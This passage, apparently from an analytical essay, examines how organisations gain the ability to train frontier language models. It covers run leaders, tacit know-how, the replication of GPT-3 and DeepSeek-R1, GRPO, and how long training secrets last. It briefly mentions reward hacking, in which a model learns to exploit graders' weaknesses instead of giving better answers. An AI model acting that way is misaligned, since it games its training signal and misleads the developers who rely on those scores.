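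Anthropic is the clearest example of people leaving one AI developer to start another. Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, founded it with other former OpenAI employees, and both companies now build frontier models. Moonshot AI is a smaller example. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did AI research at Google Brain and Meta before starting the company in 2023. It became one of China's leading developers of language models.

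More recent start-ups have raised billions of dollars. Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Within five months she had raised \$2 billion at a valuation of \$12 billion, according to OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다*. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised \$3 billion. Well-known researchers appear to find money for compute more easily than companies with compute find such researchers.

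Funding does not prove, though, that a new company can train a strong model or keep its team. Barret Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines, and by June 2026 he was on Newcomer's list of prominent people who had changed employers. A start-up with three or four people who can lead a large training run has much more to lose from one departure than DeepSeek did.

The same list includes Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, both formerly at Google. Shazeer helped invent the Transformer, and Jumper led the work on AlphaFold 2. Shazeer also helped lead Gemini, but both are best known for finding new methods. Their moves matter a great deal to companies competing at the frontier, but less to a follower, which can read about the Transformer and needs someone who can train one at scale.

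In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years and took three other researchers with him. Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate machine learning, science and engineering. 万 writes that Google plans to invest in it and supply its cloud computing. If so, the company will be nominally independent but will rely on Google for compute.

Many founders in China have chosen other work. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026 to work on world models (systems that predict how an environment will change) and AI for robots. Wang Yunhe, who led Huawei's Pangu models, founded a company that builds agents. He thinks the contest over large base models is almost over and that the next profits will come from applications.

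The recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews likewise sees fewer Chinese teams continuing to pre-train their own models. The number of organisations doing this can therefore fall even as more become able to. Lin and Wang still know how to build a language model, so if compute became cheap enough for a company like theirs to afford a large run, the company would already have someone to lead it.

Most of the named moves strengthened organisations that were already capable, and only a minority plausibly created new capable ones. Named moves are a biased sample, because journalists follow famous people and companies. An unknown engineer who left DeepSeek for a provincial laboratory or a defence institute would not appear in any of these articles, but such a move might increase the number of capable organisations more than Shazeer's did.

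### How long it takes to train a run leader

An organisation that cannot hire a run leader has to train one. There are no statistics on how long this takes, but a few careers give some idea.

According to the introduction to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay spent three years at Google Brain, where he became co-lead for the architecture of PaLM 2, before becoming chief scientist of the start-up Reka. Feinberg, who had been a researcher at Google Brain, helped fine-tune one of the first versions of Google's Bard chatbot, which came out in early 2023. By late 2024 he was leading work on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

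Yao Shunyu joined OpenAI in 2024 after a doctorate at Princeton. By July 2026 he was in charge of all of Tencent's foundation models, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI*. He rose the fastest of the three, but managing a department is different from having led a training run, and his best-known research was on agents.

These cases suggest that someone who already has a doctorate or similar research experience needs about two to four years to learn to lead a large training run. But these are cases of people who succeeded, and plenty of others must have spent four years at Google without becoming able to lead a run. All three learned at companies that were already training large models. An organisation with no experienced staff would probably need longer, because its trainees would have nobody to learn from.

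Few people can lead a frontier training run, partly because the leader has to make decisions that nobody can fully test. Feinberg explains that each new run is usually larger than any before it. The team tries ideas on small models and fits a rule that predicts how a recipe will perform with more compute. Ideas that work on small models often fail on larger ones, so the leader needs a good sense of which are likely to still work. Feinberg compares this to planning a software project in which some steps may turn out to be impossible, and he thinks the skill takes a long time to learn, often during a doctorate.

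Leading a training run is easier at a lab that is following others, because papers such as DeepSeek's describe many of the choices that worked. DeepSeek started in 2023 and finished V3 by December 2024, with a team that had mostly trained in China. Its researchers were unusually good, but it was also trying to match leading models that kept improving.

The shortage of run leaders probably delays a well-funded company or government by about a year if it can recruit one, and perhaps by two to four years if it has to train its own. A group that has to stay hidden might be unable to do either, because nearly all of the few hundred run leaders already have well-paid jobs and the group has no large runs on which someone could learn.

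## Know-how that is hard to write down

An organisation with no experienced staff has to learn from documents, which often leave out something the work requires. The chemist Michael Polanyi called the missing part tacit knowledge and summarised the idea as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). The sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defined it more practically as whatever scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot put or have not put into formulae, diagrams or instructions.

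Collins's definition of tacit knowledge includes tricks of the trade that scientists prefer to keep to themselves. These are trade secrets, because the scientists could write them down if they chose to. In his other cases, nobody is hiding anything. An expert may not realise what a learner needs to be told, and the learner may not know what to ask. Some things have to be seen to be understood. A habit can matter without anyone having noticed it. People also have abilities they cannot explain, such as speaking their own language correctly.

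Tacit know-how also differs from talent, which here means the people who hold it. Four prominent researchers left DeepSeek, but it still finished its next model, probably because their colleagues had much the same know-how.

One way to tell tacit know-how from trade secrets is to give a good outside engineering team everything a developer has published and, if the team fails, the developer's internal files as well. If it then succeeds, it was missing trade secrets. If it still fails until someone from the developer comes to help, it was missing tacit know-how. Nobody has publicly run this test on a frontier model, but physicists and weapons designers have come close to running it in their own fields.

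### Lasers, crystals and bombs

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that were trying to copy the laser and five North American ones that had passed on the technique. None had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one. Even then, their first attempts often failed, and they had to ask for more help.

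Visits helped because the people with working lasers didn't know which features mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode, which had to be short. A circuit diagram doesn't show length, so people who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

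Laser builders also took trouble over details that turned out not to matter. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One team found the electrodes impossible to make. Two other teams built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape by hand and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Sometimes the missing know-how is mostly patience. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away far more slowly than anyone in the West could measure. A Glasgow team matched the result in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague. Collins reports that the team used to accept a reading after a morning of consistent results, while their visitor kept making tiny changes for days. He also spent half as long as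 the team did pumping air out of the apparatus before each trial, so he could fit in more.

The stakes with nuclear weapons are closer to those with dangerous AI. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if bomb designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent much of the work.

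The historical cases support a weaker version of this. According to Dennis, the Livermore laboratory had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two bomb tests failed. One of them did not knock over the tower that held the device. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, so these failures don't clearly show how hard it is to copy an existing bomb. Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Much of that time must have gone into building a nuclear industry, which no document could have supplied.

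The "Nth Country Experiment" is evidence for the other side. Livermore asked three physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they did it. They never had to machine plutonium or assemble a device, so the experiment shows only that competent newcomers could produce a design. Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not be stopped.

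Tacit know-how is probably less of an obstacle in AI. A training recipe is mostly software, and anyone who obtains the software can copy it exactly, which nobody could do with a hand-filed electrode. Engineers can also watch a model's errors fall as it trains, whereas a laser that doesn't fire gives few clues about what is wrong. Practice is more expensive in AI, however. A physicist could afford to get a £2,000 laser wrong several times, but few organisations can afford several failed training runs that cost millions each.

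### What a recipe leaves out

A model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, should fall fairly smoothly during pre-training. Sometimes it jumps, and it may not come back down. Someone then has to decide whether to wait or restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, and what to change if they restart.

Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, report about 20 such spikes in the training of a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. This worked, but the team could not fully explain why. The data themselves were apparently not at fault, because the same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different saved copy. Anyone can now read about this fix, but telling a harmless fluctuation from the start of a spike still takes experience.

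Hardware also causes trouble. In a cluster of thousands of chips, some chip, cable or memory module is always close to failing, and often the only symptom is that training slows or stops. Engineers have to find the faulty part while all the other chips sit idle.

Before the run starts, its leaders must judge from small experiments what will work at full size, which is the problem Feinberg described. This seems easier in post-training than in pre-training. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert describes work on Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. About 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. The results carried over well between model sizes, but changing to a different base model caused more difficulty.

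Choosing data also depends partly on tacit knowledge. The Olmo team's method of testing data mixtures on tiny models turned some of this judgement into a procedure, but someone still had to decide which sources to try and which tests the mixture should improve. Lambert thinks that work on data nearly always brings results quickly, and that few people are willing to keep working through the experiments. If he is right, a newcomer may need persistence more than special insight.

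Test scores can mislead because they can rise when a model has learned the format of the questions or has seen the answers before. Lambert warns that relying too heavily on one evaluation can block progress elsewhere. His team scored about 1,000 versions of its models on roughly ten evaluations. Frontier developers use hundreds of evaluations, and he says good practice for handling so many is far from settled.

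Finally, someone has to organise the work so that everyone's improvements end up in a single model. Lambert recommends keeping the core team small, because only a few people can make the final decisions about architecture and data. He has seen or heard of projects going wrong when managers imposed a technical choice that experiments didn't support, or when teams forced their own contributions into the product. His advice draws partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier developers. It is hard to check, because outsiders tend to judge how well a company is organised by how good its models are.

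### How other developers copied GPT-3

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, but did not release the parameters or the training software. Other developers therefore had to work from a description, much like the British laser builders. Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied their efforts.

The first team that openly set out to replicate GPT-3, and then published a result, was at Meta. Its model, OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, about 23 months later. Cottier estimated what each project took:

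| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final run | \$12 million | \$1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | \$49 million | \$6 million |

Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. The project took less than three of the 23 months, so Meta did not spend two years learning the technique. Other companies were faster. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, in December 2020, but it had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared. Google took longer to produce a better model, which Cottier attributes more to a lack of interest than to a lack of ability.

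Meta also published its engineers' logbook from the work, which runs to more than 100 pages. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the final run, which used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. They also tried a simpler optimisation algorithm midway through, but progress stalled and they switched back.

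A newcomer can learn from the logbook which failures to expect and what Meta's engineers did about them. The logbook is less useful for learning the judgement behind each decision, because engineers on call at night mostly note what they changed.

Whether Meta succeeded is debatable. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting the study again, he probably would not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. If so, even a rich company with experienced researchers and a detailed paper produced a model worse than the original.

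By September 2022 Cottier had found 12 other models roughly similar to GPT-3. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had produced one alone. He thought that lack of access to compute had held others back most, followed by lack of expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimated that compute made up about 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. That comparison understates the importance of expertise, because salaries don't reflect how hard it is to find people with that expertise.

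The closest thing to a team of competent strangers was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3. A cloud company gave it free chips, but not enough of them, and in early 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters. Two people did most of the work. They used their chips at about 38% of theoretical speed, not far below the 41% that the Olmo 3 team achieved years later. Sid Black, the main contributor, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the group had the skill to train a full GPT-3. Cottier thought this was too optimistic but still put the chance above 20%. EleutherAI's members had already gained some know-how by training smaller models, without joining a large laboratory.

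Cottier also made a simple model of how money can make up for inexperience. In slightly rearranged form, the compute budget a project needs is

$$B = \frac{c\,Q\,K\,D}{U}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of operations in the final run and $c$ is the list price of one operation on a chip at full theoretical speed. For GPT-3 on 2022 chips, $cQ$ is about \$0.8 million. $K$ is the total compute divided by the compute for the final run, $D$ is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and $U$ is the fraction of theoretical speed it achieves.

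An expert team with its own chips might manage $K=2$, $D=0.3$ and $U=0.5$, and would need about \$1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have $K=5$, $D=0.63$ and $U=0.3$, and would need about \$8.6 million. Cottier thought that four people with two years' experience between them could manage this. $D$ differs only because one team owns its chips and the other rents them, so it makes sense to leave it out when comparing skill. The differences in $K$ and $U$, which depend much more on know-how, make the less experienced team's run about four times as expensive.

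If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, a team that cannot afford this fourfold penalty has to wait about seven months. If it can rely only on cheaper chips, with performance per dollar doubling every two years, the wait is about four years. Cottier calls the model flawed, and it assumes that an inexperienced team eventually succeeds. Still, it suggests that a rich organisation can partly make up for a lack of know-how by spending more.

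### How the know-how becomes software

Collins describes several ways a difficult technique becomes routine. Scientists may come to understand it well enough to explain it, enough of them may pick it up from each other, or someone may package it so that users no longer need the skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

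Packaging is especially easy in AI because much of the skill concerns software. OpenAI had not explained how it spread GPT-3's training over so many chips. Engineers at Nvidia worked out their own methods and published them in April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, with free software called Megatron-LM. Meta, EleutherAI and several other developers then built on it. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that with Megatron's code and enough money, a high-school student could have done it. Black, however, found the software fast but frustrating to use and extend.

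Meta later automated much of the work of keeping a training run going. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a run on up to 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, mostly because of hardware, but only three of the interruptions needed much manual work. Engineers training OPT-175B on about a sixteenth as many chips had stepped in at least 35 times. Meta did not release some of this software, but other companies sell similar tools. MosaicML, a start-up that rented out training infrastructure, reported in *Introducing MPT-7B* (2023) that it had trained a 7-billion-parameter model in nine and a half days for about \$200,000, with no human intervention. However, MosaicML was advertising its own product, and the model was small.

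Playbooks now cover some of the judgement too. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes training a model with 3 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens the loss looked normal, but the model was scoring worse than an earlier, smaller one had at the same stage. The engineers traced the problem to a mistake in how the software set random numbers on different chips, and restarted the training. By making the same comparison, a reader of the playbook could notice a similar problem without an experienced engineer's intuition.

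Lambert estimates in Interconnects that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, but he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply its methods elsewhere. These figures are one person's impressions, though he has led this kind of work.

Rented services remove the need for some skills. Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025. A customer writes a short program, run on an ordinary computer, that chooses the training examples and specifies each update to the model. Tinker carries out the updates on the company's chips and deals with scheduling and hardware failures. The customer still has to choose the data, tasks, graders and settings, so Tinker is little help to someone who doesn't know what to train on. It adapts existing open-weight models but cannot pre-train a new one.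 The company can also refuse a customer or close an account, which makes such services a poor choice for a group that has to stay hidden.

### New problems at each new scale

Playbooks and standard software deal with problems that someone has already solved. A developer that moves from 10,000 chips to 100,000 will meet failures that nobody has written about, and ideas that worked in an earlier training run may not work in the next. If every increase in scale creates new problems that take tacit knowledge to solve, publishing solutions to the old ones will never remove the barrier.

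This is a good argument about the frontier, but a follower aiming at a fixed level of capability needs only the old solutions. It may not need all of those, because the training run it has to manage gets smaller as methods improve. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using their formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss if it trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. This would take about a third of GPT-3's compute and spare the follower much of the trouble of splitting a 175-billion-parameter model across many machines, which was one of the hardest parts of copying GPT-3.

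A follower still needs someone to have written down the old solutions. Nvidia did this for GPT-3's engineering within a year, but frontier developers now publish much less, and outsiders may take longer to work out how these developers keep long reinforcement learning runs stable. A follower may also have to use different hardware. Most public software and advice is written for Nvidia chips, so a country that cannot buy them will have to solve some old problems again.

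I would guess that a well-funded company whose engineers have trained smaller models, but who lack the tacit know-how, would need several times the compute and some extra months, perhaps a year. A company starting with ordinary software engineers would need longer. This delay is largely the same as the one caused by a shortage of run leaders, so adding the two would count most of it twice. Most of what a future run leader spends two to four years learning is tacit know-how, and a company that hires an experienced one gets much of it on the first day.

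## Post-training recipes and other trade secrets

Besides tacit know-how, a newcomer may lack trade secrets, and many of the most important ones in AI now probably concern post-training. Epoch AI thinks that working out how to train reasoning models gave developers a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations have.

A post-training recipe specifies the base model, the order of the training stages, the examples for fine-tuning and the rules for discarding bad ones. For reinforcement learning it also specifies the questions, how to score the answers, how many answers to sample for each question, how long an answer may be, how far one update may move the model, and when to stop. Most of this would fit on a few pages, but working it out takes many experiments.

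### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on the same base model, V3. For one of them, R1-Zero, the company skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. It scored each response by two fixed rules, which checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers. Late in the run, the team doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both the model's score and the length of its answers jumped.

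R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, software kept the correct and readable ones, V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
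3. More fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct solutions sampled from the model after stage 2, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. More reinforcement learning, this time also on general requests, with other models grading the answers that no fixed rule could score.

After stage 1, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0%. Stage 2 raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. Someone copying the recipe without these intermediate scores might have taken the early drop as a sign of a mistake and thrown the examples away.

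Stage 4 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the graders that predict human preferences only in the last 400. If DeepSeek had used them for longer, the model could have learned to exploit their weaknesses instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can easily keep a number like 400 secret, and an outsider would have to ruin a few training runs to find a similar one.

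### How GRPO turns scores into training

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The company introduced it in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without this model and compares several answers to the same question with each other. If answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers scores $r_i$, its advantage is

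$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The version described earlier for Olmo 3 leaves out this division.

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and only the first attempt is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the tokens in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely.

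If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, as with Olmo 3. The model learns nothing from them, but the developer has still paid for the compute to generate them.

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, if one answer out of 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, but if eight are right, each gets only +1.

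GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The usual limit is 20%, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before the algorithm stops rewarding the increase. The limit has effectively no influence on how far a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise, because 20% more would take it past 1. It therefore mostly holds back unlikely tokens, including those that might begin a new line of reasoning.

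### From o1 to R1, and what R1 left out

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the algorithm, the training questions or the way it scored answers. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. R1 used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI very tentatively guesses for o1.

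DeepSeek already had a strong base model and GRPO, but it still had to work out that checking final answers would be enough to produce long and careful reasoning, and then find questions, settings and an order of stages that worked. Its base model may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek says the web pages in its training data contained many answers those models had written.

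Four months is only a rough measure of how long the secret lasted. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real gap longer. But Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic built its own version within about two weeks of the announcement. The rumour doesn't indicate how good that version was.

R1's publication helped other developers, but they still had work to do. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, describes an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's results on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 with the same base model. The ByteDance team's plain version of GRPO reached only 30%, and other groups had run into similar trouble. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details. By March 2025, two months after R1, it had found a set of changes that raised the score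 to 50%:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens rise by 28% instead of 20% | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token the same weight, in long and short answers | 42% |
| Replace groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong | 50% |

The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team made the changes, so the last change is not necessarily the most important. As the model improves, it gets more questions right every time. Its answers to those questions all get equal scores, so each batch contains fewer questions it can learn from. The last change addressed this by sampling until the team had a full batch of questions with mixed results.

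Even building the grader took some ingenuity, because software can easily misread a formula. The team had a language model rewrite each problem so that its answer was a whole number. If the original answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new problem asked for $a+b+c$.

A longer version of DeepSeek's paper, published later, supplies some of the missing details. It gives the limit on changes in token probabilities in R1's first round of reinforcement learning as 10, fifty times the usual 0.2, and calls this setting crucial. It also names the researcher who proposed a large value. DeepSeek's 10 and ByteDance's 0.28 are not directly comparable, because other parts of the two recipes differ. But both teams ran experiments to discover that the standard setting was too tight, and a sentence about it in DeepSeek's original paper could have saved ByteDance some of that work.

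### The reproduction of AlphaFold 2

The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 also had only an outline to work from. According to Epoch AI, they knew that Google DeepMind's system predicted a protein's shape directly from sets of related sequences, and roughly what kinds of components it used. They did not know the exact design, the penalties used in training or the training tricks. Their system, RoseTTAFold, came out in July 2021, about seven months after AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction competition and on the same day that DeepMind published its full method.

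The copy was good but clearly worse than AlphaFold 2. On the competition's proteins, it scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, on a standard measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. Training it took 64 chips four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates was about half of AlphaFold 2's compute.

R1 followed o1 sooner than RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2, but DeepSeek had far more staff and chips than an academic group. RoseTTAFold suggests that a small team of specialists can match most of a system's accuracy using only hints about how it works. The remaining ten-point gap in accuracy may have depended on DeepMind's unpublished details, although more compute might also have closed some of it.

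### How secrets get out

In these cases the secrets spread in several ways at once, though for RoseTTAFold the main one was inference from hints. Hints narrow the range of possibilities but rarely reveal the settings used. Even a finished product gives some hints. For instance, Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI derived them from.

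Knowing that something is possible can also lead to independent discovery. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one developer succeeds, others put much more effort into the same idea. DeepSeek had GRPO before o1 appeared, and it might have reached R1 without help from OpenAI. The o1 announcement removed the risk that large-scale reinforcement learning would lead nowhere.

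Employees who change jobs may not take documents with them, but they still know the secrets they learned. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang, one of that podcast's hosts, said that ideas spread mostly through parties in San Francisco and through people leaving one company for another, which California makes easy by not enforcing agreements against joining a competitor.

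Such knowledge goes out of date, however. Fanelli noted that Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI but, at the time of the interview, had matched only GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. They left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they could not have taken its recipe with them. But Mistral's founders, who came from Meta, built a model that Fanelli considered stronger for its size than Meta's own.

Publication reaches the most people, because anyone can read a paper without knowing someone at the company. Most of the leading American developers had stopped publishing the recipes for their language models before o1. In the interview, which seems to date from early 2024, Wang complained that outsiders still did not know GPT-4's size and were learning less over time. OpenAI had given some details of its image models, Google DeepMind still published many papers, and Anthropic published research on how models work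 internally but nothing on how it trained Claude.

So the leading American laboratories were already withholding most details of how they trained their models by the end of 2024, and OpenAI's silence about o1 continued that pattern. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the laboratories have disclosed even less since then. Several Chinese developers became more open in 2025. Baidu released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly after R1 and cited DeepSeek as one reason. By April 2026 there were signs that some companies were becoming less open. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta seemed to be retreating from open releases. These are decisions about model parameters, but a company that stops releasing its models has less reason to explain how it trained them.

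A secret can therefore become public even if the company that discovered it never publishes it. OpenAI kept o1's recipe secret, but DeepSeek published much of a similar one, and ByteDance released its code and training questions. Companies behind the leader often gain from publishing. Wang describes open releases as a recruiting tool for Meta and as marketing for Mistral.

### What anyone can download

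Any organisation with enough compute and competent engineers can start from the best fully open recipe, so it should be able to achieve at least what that recipe does. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3's training data, code, logs and intermediate models, including those for reinforcement learning. Other researchers can use these to study what each stage does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, compares 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model to find out where in post-training its answers become less varied. The ByteDance team had faced a similar problem when its model kept giving nearly identical answers.

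Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1's 79.8%. A complete recipe for R1's level of competition mathematics was thus available to anyone about 11 months after R1 and 15 months after o1. The recipe combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on answers from other developers' models. Olmo contains much less knowledge than R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Olmo scored 57.5% and R1 scored 71.5%.

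Current closed models are much further ahead, but it is hard to say by how much. The main comparison in the Olmo paper covers nine other models, all with open weights. Training compute gives a rough idea of the gap. The larger Olmo 3 base model took about $10^{24}$ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is around a fortieth of Epoch AI's guess for o1, and newer closed models have long since overtaken o1.

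Both published recipes are also less useful for training agents. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks. Olmo 3's practice tasks are mostly single questions whose answers are checked automatically. An outsider can now copy a good method for training a model to solve mathematics problems, but would have to work out much more alone to train one to carry out a long project on a computer.

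### What a secret is worth, and for how long

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in compute, if the laboratories protected them. He reasoned that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year. A company that kept several years of such progress to itself would need far less compute than its rivals to build the same model.

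Wang takes nearly the opposite view: "if an idea is valuable, it'll find its way out". The disagreement is mainly about time. If algorithms improve by a factor of $g$ each year and each secret lasts $t$ years, the leader's secrets are worth at most

$$M = g^{\,t}$$

times as much compute. With Aschenbrenner's threefold rate, secrets that last two years are worth a factor of ten and secrets that last four years are worth a hundred. If they last only the seven months that AlphaFold 2's did, they are worth a factor of two. With Epoch AI's faster estimate of tenfold a year, seven months is worth nearly fourfold. These multiples are upper limits, because $g$ includes improvements that somebody published straight away.

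The known cases suggest that secrets do not last long, but they are a biased sample, because outsiders can only date the end of a secret if someone rediscovers it. A useful method that a company has kept to itself for three years would not be among the known cases. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about some secrets, even though o1's did not last.

Rediscovery also takes compute, though it is not clear how much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments for the Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute for R1. Among innovations that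 needed significant compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year.

These figures are low because Barnett counts only experiments that appeared in the papers. He leaves out failed ideas, much of the later testing at larger scale, everything in post-training, and whatever closed laboratories have found and kept secret. A follower that knows exactly which idea to test could need only similar amounts, but one that has only hints must also run experiments that fail. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments took more than 91% of the compute at every stage of post-training for the Olmo 3 family, so finding a recipe can take more than ten times as much compute as the final runs. The last 21 days of Olmo 3.1 Think's reinforcement learning alone would cost about \$226,000 at \$2 per chip-hour. A well-funded company could easily afford ten times that, but a university group probably could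 not, and the cost would be higher for larger models.

Having the recipe makes this much cheaper. The Olmo team only had to try four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning when it moved its recipe from smaller models to the larger one. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours, or \$74,000.

How long a secret stays useful also depends on who is trying to get it. Schneider asked what would happen if a foreign government stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails. Fanelli answered that OpenAI had trained the model two years earlier, so the thief would already be two years behind. That delay matters to a rival at the frontier, but much less to a follower that only wants to reach GPT-4's level and can still use a two-year-old recipe.

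o1's secret lasted about four months for a follower as capable as DeepSeek, six for one as capable as ByteDance's team with R1 to copy, and 15 for one that had to wait for a complete open recipe. Trade secrets will probably delay well-funded organisations at most levels of capability by less than a year, and weaker ones by one or two years. The estimate for weaker organisations assumes that capable followers such as DeepSeek keep publishing. If they stopped, organisations that can run their own experiments would still catch up, but the rest might wait much longer.

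## Proprietary data

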